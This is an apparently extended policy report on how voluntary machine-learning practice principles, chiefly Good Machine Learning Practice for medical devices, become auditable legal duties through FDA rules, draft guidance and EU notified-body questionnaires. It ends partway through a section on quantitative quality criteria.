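# Turning voluntary machine-learning practice principles into legal duties that can be audited

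## What makes a principle checkable

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Regulators, standards bodies and companies have published many statements of how to do it well. Most are voluntary, but some have since become law or gained legal weight in another way.

Three kinds of voluntary text have drawn lawmakers' attention. Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) consists of ten guiding principles for medical devices. Regulators first issued it in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators align their rules, adopted it in January 2025. The AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is general guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for organisations that build or use AI. In a safety framework, a developer of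 the most capable ("frontier") models sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

### The trouble with principles

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and these had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this apparent consensus meant less than it seemed to. He asked whether an approach that works for doctors would work for AI developers, and found four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

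Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas an AI company owes its fiduciary duties to shareholders. Over medicine's long professional history, scandals have led to sharper rules, as the experiments of Nazi doctors led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Medicine also has ethics committees, licensing schemes and precedents that are used to apply a principle to a decision about one patient. A doctor who falls badly short of professional standards can lose the licence to practise, but a programmer expelled from a professional association can carry on programming.

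Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This research concerns codes of conduct in general, so it applies to AI principles by analogy, though the analogy is close. A developer can sign a code that nobody enforces without changing its practices, and signing may improve its reputation.

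Guidelines can also agree on principles but disagree about what they mean. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped the published guidelines and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed on what each principle meant, whom it concerned and how to put it into practice.

There are nonetheless serious reasons to leave principles general. One is that the technology changes. When IMDRF adopted the GMLP principles, it noted that medical device makers had begun to build on generative models that other companies had trained, and that the science of measuring these models' performance was still maturing. A precise test written a few years earlier would have suited a different kind of product. Another reason is that contexts differ. Mittelstadt himself grants that vague wording, at best, lets people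 specify a requirement to suit the case, and that nobody can deduce a specific requirement from a principle without facts about the technology and its use. A fixed test may also lead people to meet its exact wording while neglecting its purpose.

These are good reasons to keep numbers out of statutes, but weaker reasons to have no test at all. A developer required to make a product "fair" will settle on a working meaning of the word before the product ships. However, people outside the company may not be able to see that meaning, dispute it or hold the company to it.

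### Five parts of an auditable duty

An auditable duty is a legal obligation that an outsider can check and a regulator can enforce. It has five parts:

1. Someone who owes something: a defined class of people or companies, and a stated thing that they must do.
2. A criterion, the test that an assessor compares the evidence with.
3. Required evidence, such as test results, logs or descriptions of data, which the duty-holder must produce or keep.
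4. An assessor who is entitled to examine that evidence.
5. A consequence for failure.

Most obviously, principles lack audit criteria. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, define these as verifiable or observable conditions that let an auditor form "an unambiguous opinion" from evidence the auditor can obtain. They have audited hiring software and model their framework on financial auditing. In their framework, an audit ends in a determination, such as pass or fail. A risk assessment has a more open-ended result, such as a ranked list of dangers, which may be useful but gives a regulator nothing to enforce.

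### One principle, taken through all five

Few people in the field would dispute that test data should be independent of training data. Developers test a model on different examples from those it was trained on, because it can score well on its training examples without having learned anything useful. The two sets can overlap in subtle ways. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, mentions melanoma photographs in which the diseased cases include a ruler (January 2025). A model can learn to detect the ruler, and if the test photographs contain rulers too, its developers will have a hard time noticing the problem.

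A checkable principle specifies who must do what. The fourth GMLP principle in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) calls for training and test sets to be "appropriately independent of one another", but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for this. IMDRF presents the ten principles as a "call to action" to standards organisations, regulators and similar bodies, so device makers are not the main audience. A draft follow-up, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), does address manufacturers, but it says only that it is important for them to *consider* how much data they need to keep the two sets independent, which is easy to do and hard to fail at.

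The US federal regulation *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images. The software's maker must also have a plan, authorised in advance, for modifying it. A company that wants to sell such software under this regulation has a specific duty: "The test dataset must be independent from data used in training/development".

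The criterion that training and test data be "appropriately" independent is harder to check. Suppose a company has 10,000 heart scans from a single hospital. It could divide them into training and test sets at random, which may put scans of the same patient in both. It could divide them by patient, or it could train on these scans and get its test scans from another hospital. IMDRF lists patients, sites and data acquisition as sources of dependence that developers should address, which rules out the random split. But "appropriately" leaves open whether dividing by patient is good enough when every scan comes from the same machines.

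The FDA's draft guidance comes much closer to a checkable rule. It says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and that the maker should keep the test data out of the development process. For clinical validation, the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This is specific enough that an outsider with a list of hospitals can tell whether a test set passes. It is not yet a legal duty, because the FDA labels the guidance a draft and non-binding.

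The binding regulation is less exact on this point than the non-binding guidance. It does not define "independent", so a reviewer has to find the meaning elsewhere. It is more specific about the size of the test set, which must include enough cases from each important subgroup of patients and equipment for the maker to estimate performance in that subgroup, with confidence intervals (the range within which the true figure plausibly lies). The regulation sets no minimum accuracy.

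The regulation also requires the maker to supply specific evidence, namely a detailed description of the training data, including how people annotated the images, along with test protocols and results. Part of this goes on the label, where buyers can read it. The FDA assesses the evidence, because makers of this type of software must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market.

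US law automatically puts any new type of device in class III, where makers need premarket approval, until the FDA decides otherwise. The Federal Register order that added the regulation to the code, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), moved this type to class II, which has the less burdensome 510(k) process. Devices that do not meet the requirements just described fall back into class III.

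Caption Health, whose software estimates the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, requested the classification in September 2022. The FDA granted it in February 2023, and the text entered the code on 17 June 2026. People who worry that detailed rules lag behind technology can cite these dates, although the classification applied from 2023.

### What an assessor looks at

A company can keep its test data separate from its training data and still sell a poor product, so it matters what the assessor examines. *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists many things that can be assessed. The ones that recur in AI are products, processes and claims.

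An assessor can check a product directly, for instance by running imaging software on scans from a hospital that the maker never used, or by studying the results of such a run. An assessor can also check a process by looking at how the maker works. Europe's notified bodies, the organisations, usually private, that EU member states designate to assess products before sale, take this second approach. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire from their association, Team-NB, and its German counterpart, asks whether the manufacturer documents how it keeps test data out of training and whether it can reproduce its test results. It states that its requirements apply to processes, not products, on the ground that only attention to the whole life cycle can make an AI device safe.

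To check a statement, the assessor compares what a company has claimed with what is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists this separately from judging the companies' systems and practices against policies, regulations and best practice. The separation is sensible because confirming that a company tested its model on data from two hospitals does not show whether two hospitals were enough, and because a company can keep all its promises by promising very little.

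### Who does the looking

The CEN-CENELEC draft defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the audit criteria are met. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or pays somebody else to do so. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the result examines the organisation, as when a hospital inspects a supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both sides.

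Lam and colleagues class audit work by outside contractors as internal if it lacks robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. By their definition, an independent auditor either has no contract with the company it audits or, if that company pays the fee, works under rigorous safeguards.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies audit their own systems before release against their declared principles, which can act as a "North Star" while formal standards are missing. These first-party audits may well improve products, but they give outsiders little to rely on, and Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. They recommend third-party auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. They also warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within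 days or weeks, so they want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds.

Independent auditors still have to decide whether to run the tests themselves, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment. They prefer indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor judges the evidence. Indirect verification is cheaper at scale and spares auditors from judging their own tests, but they concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. An FDA review of a maker's test results is largely indirect, so it depends heavily on the evidence the maker submits.

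### Legal routes from voluntary text to duty

The most direct route is incorporation, in which a legislature or regulator copies the content of a voluntary text into binding law or orders people to follow the text by name. The imaging regulation, for example, includes the content of a GMLP principle, if not its exact words.

Presumption of conformity is the main European method. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements for a product, process or service, and it is not legally binding by itself. EU lawmakers write "essential requirements", which specify the results to achieve but leave the technical solutions open. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard that fills in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.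 A company may use another solution, but it must then show in the conformity assessment that it meets the requirements. The company itself or an outside body carries out this assessment, which determines whether a product complies with the law.

A safe harbour rewards companies for following a named framework, without requiring them to, by protecting them from liability either fully or through a defence in court. Fryc reports in *Incentives or Obligations?* that Texas gives such a defence to developers and users of AI systems that comply with the NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework.

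A buyer can make compliance with a voluntary text a condition of the contract, and can end the contract or sue if the seller does not comply. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this in their own purchasing and to require audits of frontier AI, above all in health and defence.

A law can require a company to publish a policy and follow it but leave most of the content to the company, which then writes much of the criterion it is judged by. California's law on frontier AI works like this, and Fryc notes that developers must also disclose whether and how far they build recognised standards into their approach.

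Courts can give a voluntary text legal weight without a statute. Judges in negligence cases have long treated industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care required, and Fryc argues the NIST AI RMF is already acquiring this role. The standard-of-care decisions Fryc cites involve a school district and a cruise line, so the claim about AI is still mostly a forecast.

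## Good Machine Learning Practice in US medical-device regulation

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator jointly published the ten GMLP principles on 27 October 2021 as a foundation for future good practice, and named the IMDRF among the bodies that could build on them. The IMDRF released its own draft in July 2024 and the final version, numbered N88, in January 2025.

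The principles cover four areas:

- Principles 1 and 2 concern how a company works. Its staff should understand what the device is for, draw on several disciplines throughout its life, and follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security.
- Principles 3 to 5 concern data. Datasets should represent the patients the device is meant for, and training data should be independent of test data. The reference standard, which is the best available answer about each patient and the yardstick for scoring the model, should suit its purpose.
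- Principles 6 to 8 concern design and testing. The model should suit the available data and the intended use, and tests should reflect clinical conditions. They should also measure how well clinicians and software perform together, because good software can still mislead a hurried doctor.
- Principles 9 and 10 concern the device in use. Users should get clear information, including how the model performs for different groups of patients, and makers should monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining them.

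Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call the final principles "practically identical" to those of 2021, but some of the small changes matter for auditing. In 2021 the regulators wrote that data collection protocols "should ensure" that the relevant patients are sufficiently represented. In the IMDRF version, N88, the protocols "aim to ensure" this. N88 also replaces reference data based on the best available methods with reference standards that are "fit-for-purpose", and makes the extent of external validation proportionate to risk. These changes make the principles easier to apply to a wide range of devices, but also make it harder for an auditor to show that a manufacturer has not met them.

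Elsewhere the IMDRF asked for more, adding reproducibility to the list of good engineering practices. The 2021 principle on human factors applied where a model has a "human in the loop". N88 drops that condition and adds over-reliance and foreseeable misuse to the things a maker should consider.

### How good manufacturing practice became law

The IMDRF has no power to make law in its members' territories, so N88 could not have bound device makers even with more precise wording. Each regulator would have to adopt the principles into its own system to make them binding.

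US regulators have already made another kind of "good practice" a legal duty. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to follow current good manufacturing practice, and the FDA issued the first detailed rules in 1963. In 1976 Congress gave the agency similar power over medical devices, and rules for device makers followed in 1978. Under both statutes a product made in breach of the rules counts as adulterated, so its maker breaks the law by selling it even if nobody has shown that the product is faulty.

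That last feature gives a code of practice its force, because an inspector can act on a bad process without waiting for a bad product. Congress also left the details to the FDA, which can revise them without a new statute. GMLP has no comparable statute behind it, so its content binds US device makers only where it overlaps with rules that exist for other reasons.

### The quality-system rule

The broadest of those rules is the current device manufacturing regulation. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated by reference ISO 13485:2016, a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for quality management systems at medical-device companies, so following the standard is now a federal duty. A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented processes an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements.

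The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, according to *Quality Management System Regulation*, its page of answers to common questions. The change therefore affects inspections more than what manufacturers must do. FDA investigators may now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted. They may also read records from before February 2026.

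Opening internal audits to the regulator may make them less frank, because staff will expect an inspector to read them. The FDA responds that manufacturers must already give such documents to other regulators and will bear no extra burden, but this does not address whether staff will write less frankly.

A certificate of conformity with ISO 13485 does not exempt a company from FDA inspections, and the FDA neither requires nor issues such certificates. Outside auditors check conformity with the standard every year on a three-year plan, while the FDA schedules inspections by risk and checks compliance with its own regulations. If ISO revises the standard, the 2016 edition remains the law in the United States until the FDA amends the regulation.

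The link to machine learning is indirect. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists quality-system duties that matter for AI. Under the rule in force at the time, makers had to have procedures for validating a device's design, including tests under actual or simulated conditions of use. They also had to review and approve design changes before implementing them. ISO 13485 now sets such duties, which apply to a model much as they apply to an infusion pump.

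General duties of this kind do not specify what makes a good test set. A company could document every design decision, follow each of its procedures and still test its model on scans from the hospital that supplied the training data. European standards bodies have written a separate quality-management standard for AI, EN 18286, whereas the FDA relies on the general standard. The FDA also generally does not assess quality-system compliance when it reviews a 510(k). The independence of test data is therefore mainly a matter for the premarket submission.

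### Independent test data, from principle to reviewer

For a 510(k), a premarket reviewer decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one. For a high-risk device, the reviewer decides whether there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Neither decision requires finding that the company followed GMLP, but both require test results the reviewer can trust, which is why independent test data matter.

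The draft guidance is the FDA's fullest account of what it wants to see, and the agency presents it as a continuation of its work on GMLP. In its plans for fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, for documents it publishes if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made the guidance a top priority for fiscal 2027, so the text was still a draft in October 2026. The fiscal 2027 plans also include a first draft of guidance on generative AI, on which the FDA (2026) had asked for comments in August.

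Even final guidance would not bind anyone. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means "recommended", and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. Guidance still matters because it shows companies what reviewers are likely to ask about.

In its draft guidance, the FDA turns the principle's loose wording on independence into a set of documents. The company describes how it divided its development data into subsets for training, tuning and evaluating the tuning, and which activities used each subset. It also describes the controls that kept test data away from development, explains why its validation is a robust external check, names the clinical sites that supplied data, and gives the collection period.

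The FDA asks companies to identify each data collection site uniquely and to refer to it consistently throughout the submission. Information about development data belongs in the software description, separately from information about validation data. With consistent identifiers, a reviewer can compare the two lists of sites and see any overlap.

Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model, but under the device regulations it means confirming with objective evidence that the finished device meets the needs of its intended use. A company that reported its tuning results as validation would be reporting performance on data that had already shaped the model. The FDA therefore asks companies not to use the word for training or tuning.

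The list of sites is good evidence that the test data came from elsewhere. The reviewer cannot tell from it whether an engineer looked at the test results and adjusted the model, and for that has only the company's description of its own controls. The FDA may ask for more information, and a company that fails to show substantial equivalence does not get 510(k) clearance. An inspector could later check who had access to the test data, but only if the company kept records.

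### Device types with binding test rules

For some types of device, the FDA has written this kind of content into law as special controls, the binding conditions that apply to a class II device type. The imaging-software rule is one example. An FDA order of January 2020 required makers of one type of radiology software to give a detailed summary of their performance tests, including the characteristics of the dataset and results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. The order came 21 months before the FDA helped to publish the GMLP principles, so they cannot be its source. The special controls and GMLP more plausibly both come from the agency's experience of reviewing devices.

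The FDA sets special controls of this sort one device type at a time, when it grants a De Novo request. A company makes this request to have a new kind of device moved to a lower class. Later makers can then use that device as the comparison for their own 510(k), as PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains for the imaging software, but they must meet the same controls.

On 30 November 2026 the FDA codified the classifications of two more types of software, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One type predicts how tissue responds to ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue, and the other analyses images from capsules that patients swallow. Both classifications had applied since December 2023, nearly three years before they entered the Code of Federal Regulations. An AI device of a type without special controls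 must still pass premarket review where the law requires it, but no regulation specifies what its test data must look like.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer can improve a machine-learning model after release by retraining it on new data, which creates a problem for a regulatory system built around approving finished products. Normally, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get permission for specified changes in advance.

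Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance on them for AI devices in April 2023 and replaced it with a final version on 4 December 2024, as King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software* (2024) reports. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

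A plan has three main parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells heart-imaging software and wants it to work with a new brand of scanner. In its protocol, the company might commit to retraining the model on scans from that brand and testing the new version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. It might also commit to releasing the new version only if the average error stays below a stated figure and does not rise for any major group of patients.

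When the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the company can make the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. If the new version misses the target, the company cannot release it under the plan. Any change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules.

The arrangement avoids the objection that products differ too much for one fixed test, because the maker proposes the number for its own product, the FDA decides whether to accept it, and the authorisation then binds the maker to it. This is the closest that GMLP content comes in US law to a complete auditable duty on retraining, the subject of the tenth principle.

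The company has an interest in proposing a target it can easily meet, and the FDA's main chance to object comes before the first update. After that, the company tests each new version itself, and the FDA does not have to look at the results before release. Developers also learn something about the test data each time they see how a version scored, so after enough rounds the test set is no longer independent in any useful sense. In its 2026 draft framework, the IMDRF suggests that makers track how often they use data so that they can spot overuse and retire a dataset early.

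Few companies had adopted the plans by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised that year (16.7%) reported a PCCP. The paper suggests that manufacturers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice. That may be right, but the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, so nearly all of these companies prepared their submissions using only the draft. Some may also have had no plans to retrain their models.

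### The IMDRF's life-cycle draft

The IMDRF has meanwhile tried to make the principles easier to use. Its draft *Technical Framework* (N93), published on 7 April 2026, divides the life of an AI device into eight steps. The IMDRF states that the document is neither regulation nor guidance and does not imply that national rules will converge. Regulators may adopt some or all of its concepts. An appendix matches the principles to each step as follows.

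| Life-cycle step | GMLP principles |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | All ten |
| Data collection and management | 3, 4, 5 |
| Model building and tuning | 2, 6 |
| Verification and validation, including clinical evaluation | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| Deployment | 10 |
| Operations and monitoring | 10 |
| Real-world performance evaluation | 10 |
| Sunsetting (withdrawing the device) | 9 |

The appendix also attaches principle 9, on information for users, to the draft's separate chapter on transparency and labelling.

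A developer can use the table to look up which principles matter at a given stage. It is less useful to an auditor because it links principles to activities but not to evidence or to a test of success. By contrast, European notified bodies use a questionnaire to get specific answers from the manufacturer.

The match is also rough in places. The IMDRF's text on real-world performance describes clinicians who often override a device even though monitoring shows the model working as expected, and suggests that the maker investigate. This example shows why principle 7, on the human-AI team, matters after release, but the appendix lists only principle 10 for that step. Principle 2 covers the infrastructure for deploying and monitoring a model, but the appendix does not list it at either stage.

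The body of the draft goes further than the appendix. The IMDRF says it is essential for makers to settle preliminary validation strategies during planning, including acceptance criteria, thresholds and statistical methods. The draft lists common measures, such as precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds), but gives no values for them. That is sensible for a document that covers every kind of AI device, since an error rate acceptable for a screening tool may be dangerous in software that guides surgery. A regulator that adopted this part could still require each maker to set its threshold before seeing the test results, and an inspector could check dated records to confirm this.

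For devices already in use, the IMDRF recommends setting triggers in advance, such as a sustained decline in a safety-critical measure or a large gap between patient groups. It calls this "helpful", a weaker word than it uses for planning. To turn the recommendation into a duty, someone would have to replace "helpful" with "must" and specify who checks compliance.

### What the public record shows

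Researchers outside the FDA cannot read premarket submissions, so they study the summaries the agency publishes when it authorises a device. These summaries leave out much of what makers should consider under the principles.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study, used the FDA's decision summaries to compare devices cleared before and after 2021. Overall, the summaries for 95.5% of devices had no demographic information, and those for 91.3% had no bias assessment. The researchers counted a bias assessment only if the summary reported performance separately for groups defined by race or ethnicity, sex, age or another factor. A device would therefore count among the 91.3% even if its maker had submitted such an analysis to the FDA, as long as the summary omitted it.

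The study of 2024 authorisations found somewhat better reporting of demographics, though from a low base. Race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the summaries it covered. Fewer than one in five summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which measure how well a device identifies people with and without a condition. The two studies covered different periods and used different measures, so they cannot show how much of any change came from the 2021 principles. Even with a clean before-and-after comparison, it would be hard to separate the effect of the principles from that of changes in the kinds of device companies were bringing to market.

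*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries of FDA-authorized artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, published in August 2026, explains that the gap is hard to interpret because manufacturers may give the FDA detailed information on development, validation and risk management, but legal and confidentiality constraints mean that only part of it appears in public summaries and labelling. Missing information in a summary is therefore weak evidence that a company skipped a test, but much stronger evidence that doctors, patients and hospital buyers cannot check whether the company did it. Principle 9 is partly meant to let them check.

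*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) looked beyond the summaries for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers took trial registrations from links in the FDA's summary pages, checked them by hand, and ran an automated search of the medical literature for published results. HealthDay reports that they linked only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and that only three studies measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Their method would miss a trial that a company had registered but not linked to the device, though a few missed trials would not change these results much. Principle 8 calls for clinically relevant testing, which a maker can do without a prospective trial by running its software on stored scans.

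Recalls give a rough idea of what happens after authorisation. RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of 903 devices cleared up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 (4.8%), on average 1.2 years after authorisation. These figures cannot establish whether better machine-learning practice would have prevented the recalls, because the public record does not show how closely each maker had followed the principles.

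The FDA's draft guidance would narrow the information gap if companies followed it. It recommends that companies include subgroup analyses in their submissions, and its sample 510(k) summary contains a model card, a short structured description of a model. Companies can leave the card out until the FDA turns such recommendations into requirements.

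## How EU notified bodies question makers of machine-learning devices

The FDA reviews manufacturers' evidence itself, but in the European Union the maker of a machine-learning device usually submits its evidence to a notified body, which assesses it under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. Two associations of notified bodies have published the questions assessors ask these makers, and they cite the legal clause or standard behind most of the questions.

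### From application to certificate

Every manufacturer must assess its device against the MDR before selling it, and the device's risk class determines whether an outsider checks the result. For most devices in class I, the lowest class, the manufacturer's own declaration is enough. From class IIa upwards, a notified body generally has to assess the technical documentation, as the notified body BSI tells applicants in *MDR Documentation Submission* (2026). The MDR puts software in class IIa or higher if its output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, which covers nearly all medical machine learning.

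A manufacturer may apply to only one notified body at a time for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals. According to Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), notified bodies typically audit the quality management system and review the technical documentation before granting a certificate.

In the audit, assessors check who approves a design change, how staff handle complaints, and whether the records match the written procedures. Most manufacturers build their quality system on ISO 13485, which is voluntary in the EU.

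The manufacturer's technical documentation has to show how a particular device meets every applicable safety and performance requirement in Annex I of the MDR. Team-NB warns that a collection of test reports is not enough, because each report should refer to the numbered risks in the manufacturer's risk assessment. If software reads chest X-rays, for example, "misses pneumonia" would be a numbered risk, and the report on how many pneumonia cases the software finds would cite that number. Several people at the notified body read the documentation, and they may ask for documents that no published list mentions. They must also write an assessment report, and RAPS's *MDCG guidance addresses NB assessments of technical documentation under MDR* covers recent EU guidance on what goes into it.

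A certificate lasts up to five years, during which the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and at least once without warning. The manufacturer monitors the device under a written post-market surveillance plan and needs approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. If the requirements are no longer met, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, and a manufacturer that loses it can no longer place the device on the market.

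For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, assessors review in depth only the files of representative examples from a manufacturer's range. A reform proposed by the European Commission would have them review only one device per category or group, according to the consultancy NAMSA's summary, *Impact on MDR & IVDR Technical Documentation*. The reform was still a proposal when RAPS's *Experts review the state of play for MDR/IVDR amid proposed reforms* (2026) appeared.

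Very little of this questioning is visible to outsiders. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out most diagnostic software. The researchers who counted missing demographic data in the FDA's summaries would usually have found no equivalent summaries in Europe.

### The questionnaire

Team-NB and its German counterpart, IG-NB, adopted their joint 28-page questionnaire on 14 November 2024. It names 33 authors. IG-NB had written the earlier versions alone and published the first in November 2020, almost a year before the GMLP principles came out. The 2024 version's bibliography does not include GMLP or any other IMDRF document. The two texts still cover much of the same ground, probably because their writers had seen the same problems.

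The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities coordinate how they apply the MDR, asked notified bodies for common guidance in an August 2022 paper on the bodies' limited capacity. The MDCG wanted the guidance to make applications smoother for manufacturers, and did not ask for a new test of good machine learning.

The questionnaire has about 190 questions, which follow a product from the first staffing decisions to its withdrawal.

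| Stage | Questions | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and documentation | 7 | Which AI skills does each role need? |
| Intended use, users and risks | 34 | How do alternatives to AI compare on benefit and safety? |
| Software requirements and security | 24 | What does the system do with unsuitable inputs? |
| Data | 38 | How many records are there, and why is that enough? |
| Model development and evaluation | 30 | Why not use a simpler, more interpretable model? |
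| Software, instructions, usability and clinical evaluation | 35 | Do users check the results or trust them blindly? |
| Release | 4 | Has the manufacturer accepted the remaining risks? |
| After release | 18 | At what threshold will the manufacturer reassess benefit and risk? |

The paper lists references under each question. These may be clauses of the MDR and its sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics, clauses of medical-device standards, or "supplementary" standards for AI in general. A slash marks a question with no references. Five of the eight questions on labelling have only a slash, as do the last six of the eleven on evaluation. Those six include the question about simpler models, so a manufacturer with a weak answer to it has not obviously broken any rule.

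To see how much the references add, suppose a company makes software that examines photographs of moles and flags possible melanomas. It intends the software for adults across the EU.

### Imbalanced data

The third GMLP principle is that datasets should represent the intended patients. Team-NB and IG-NB turn this into the question of whether the manufacturer assesses the risk from imbalanced datasets, given the population the device is for. A dataset is imbalanced when some kinds of patient or outcome are scarce in it.

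The question cites sections 1, 3 and 5 of Annex I of the MDR. Section 1 requires a device to be safe and effective, with risks that are acceptable when weighed against its benefits. Section 3 requires a risk management system. Section 5 concerns user errors, which have little to do with the make-up of a dataset. The question also cites the parts of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, on identifying hazards and estimating risks. None of these provisions mentions data, but a melanoma detector that fails on dark skin is a hazard, and the law already requires the manufacturer to look for hazards.

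The company would show a breakdown of its photographs by skin type, age, sex and clinic, next to figures for the population it means to serve. A later question suggests comparing the data with scientific publications, registries and figures from Germany's Federal Statistical Office. Bayern Innovativ's *AI meets Medtech*, a 2024 guide for small firms, adds that differences in how cameras or sensors are calibrated can also bias a model. The company would then list poor performance on under-represented groups as a hazard in its risk file, estimate its likelihood and severity, and describe what it did about it.

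Suppose 4% of the photographs show dark skin. No clause or question sets a minimum, so the assessor has to judge whether 4% is enough. The assessor also has to judge the company's remedy, which could be to collect more photographs, narrow the intended use, or print a warning in the instructions. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings, so an assessor has good grounds to reject a warning on its own. But two assessors could reasonably disagree about how many extra photographs would be enough.

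### Data splits

GMLP calls for training data to be independent of test data. On this point, Team-NB and IG-NB ask manufacturers in what ratio they divided their data, why they chose that ratio, and how they kept the mix of patients similar across the sets. They also ask how manufacturers make sure that test data has not served "in both training and validating the model". Read literally, this wording would allow a test set that developers had used only for tuning, but it presumably means that test data should serve in neither.

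The reference for the ratio is ISO 13485's clause on design validation, which requires a documented plan with acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a rationale for the sample size. This fits reasonably well. The reference for keeping test data separate is two items in the clause on design planning, one on methods for tracing design outputs back to design inputs and the other on resources and staff competence. Neither mentions keeping datasets apart. The supplementary reference, ISO/IEC 5338, is closer to the subject because it covers the life cycle of AI systems, but it is a general AI standard with no special standing under the MDR.

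The melanoma company would show a written protocol for the split and a list of patient identifiers for each set, so that the assessor could look for patients who appear in both. The associations ask whether the manufacturer keeps its datasets under version control and records which data it used for training, validation and testing. With those records, an assessor can check the order of events rather than rely only on the company's word. The associations also ask whether the company has ruled out label leakage, where the input reveals the answer, as the rulers did in the FDA's melanoma example.

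The assessor must still decide what kind of separation is enough. Dividing the photographs by patient would satisfy the questions as written but not the FDA's draft guidance. Team-NB and IG-NB ask the manufacturer to justify where it collected its data and to analyse how the location affects the data. An assessor can therefore press for data from a second clinic, but the questions do not oblige the manufacturer to provide it.

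### Quantitative quality criteria

Several GMLP principles depend on measuring how well a model works in clinical conditions, but none specifies a figure. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer derives quantitative criteria from the intended use, in line with the state of the art and available benchmarks. They also ask whether it considers measures such as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for software that classifies cases, or average error for software that estimates a number.

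The choice of measure can decide whether the product looks good. Suppose the test set has 1,000 photographs, 50 of them melanomas. Software that calls every mole harmless is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%, but finds no cancer. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 45 of the 50 melanomas and correctly clears 855 of the 950 harmless moles. Its accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, which is lower than that of the software that finds no cancer. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% for the first product and 90% for the second.

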